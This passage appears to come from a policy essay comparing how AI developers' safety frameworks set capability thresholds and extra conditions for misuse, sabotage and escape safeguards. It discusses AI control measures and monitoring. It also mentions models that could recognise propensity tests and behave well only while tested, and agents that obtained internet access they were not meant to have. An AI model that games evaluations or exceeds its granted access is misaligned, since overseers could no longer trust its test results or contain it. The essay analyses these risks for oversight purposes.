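Google's approach has an advantage in guarding against sabotage. If the company could measure concealment well, a separate threshold for it could catch the secretive model that scored only 35 on the invented scale, without triggering misuse safeguards earlier.

Separate thresholds are less useful when they are vague. For example, the consequences of crossing one of OpenAI's exploratory loss-of-control tiers are less certain than those of crossing its High cyber threshold. A company with two thresholds also has to keep both up to date and decide what to do when a model is clearly above one and close to the other.

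### Adding a condition to capability

In the fourth design, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs further safeguards only if a second condition is also met. For Google's level on stealth and situational awareness, that condition concerns the model's propensities. Once a model reaches the level, Google can accept the risk if it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require.

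The exception applies only at this level. At the higher AI research levels, Google considers how a model tends to behave as part of judging the remaining risk, but good behaviour is not a separate ground for accepting the model. Good behaviour also plays no part in Google's misuse rules, which makes sense because a well-behaved model could still help someone who lied about their purpose.

The condition could prevent a lot of unnecessary expense. In the cost example, misalignment would cause losses of 500 units a month and control measures cost 20. The company should go without the measures only if the chance that its model is misaligned is below 20 divided by 500, or 4 per cent. If the possible losses were 50,000 units a month, the chance would have to be below 0.04 per cent.

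No existing test can establish a figure that precisely. The exception also depends on propensity tests, which provide the weakest evidence for the models it covers. The situational awareness and stealth that bring a model to Google's level would also help it recognise such a test and behave well during it. Good behaviour should therefore count less towards the exception the more clearly a model meets the capability condition.

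Google could reply that tests of behaviour are only one source of evidence. It also considers past incidents, and a developer may know how it trained a model and how earlier versions behaved in ordinary use. A long record of unsupervised work without problems would be some evidence too, though a new model has no such record when the company first has to decide.

OpenAI treats good alignment results as one layer of protection and keeps the other layers in place. It called Astra its most aligned model to date but still added more monitoring for it than for any earlier model. OpenAI wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger these safeguards. Its approach takes more resources than Google's exception but is safer if the propensity tests are wrong.

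A condition about affordances is easier to check. OpenAI's monitoring rule for reinforcement learning and evaluations, for example, applies only when a sufficiently capable model uses tools. Staff can see from a model's settings which tools it has, without guessing at its aims. Google's reference to "high-risk" internal deployments can serve a similar purpose, since a model that only summarises documents can do less harm than one that edits the company's code.

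This condition can also fail. OpenAI intended its July agents to have no internet access, but they got it anyway. A company that relies on affordances therefore needs to check what access a model actually has.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Real example | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, one response | Anthropic's 2023 policy | When the response works against both actors, as a halt does | Some measures have no adversary to work against |
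| One threshold, two responses | OpenAI's High cyber threshold | When both harms need about the same level of ability | One misjudged test can remove both sets of safeguards |
| Two thresholds | Google's separate cyber and stealth levels | When the harms need different abilities | The developer has twice as many chances to miss something |
| Capability with a further condition | Google's propensity exception and OpenAI's rule for tool use | When the developer can check the condition | Propensity is hard to verify, and a model may get more access than intended |

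One threshold can trigger safeguards against both misuse and escape, provided that each set has its own starting point. The second design fits these two harms best. Both require a long operation, and on the invented scale a threshold at 40 is on time for the scam operation and early for escape. The developer can begin misuse safeguards at release and control measures as soon as the model has tools. OpenAI handled Astra in a similar way, but only after an incident as well as a threshold.

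Sabotage needs a different trigger, because it may require less autonomy than misuse and depends more on concealment and access. For sabotage, the rule about tools looks more dependable than the exception about propensity, since under that rule the company has to verify something it controls. The safety documentation that OpenAI wants for frontier training runs would go further, because it would be required regardless of how a model scored on an autonomy test.
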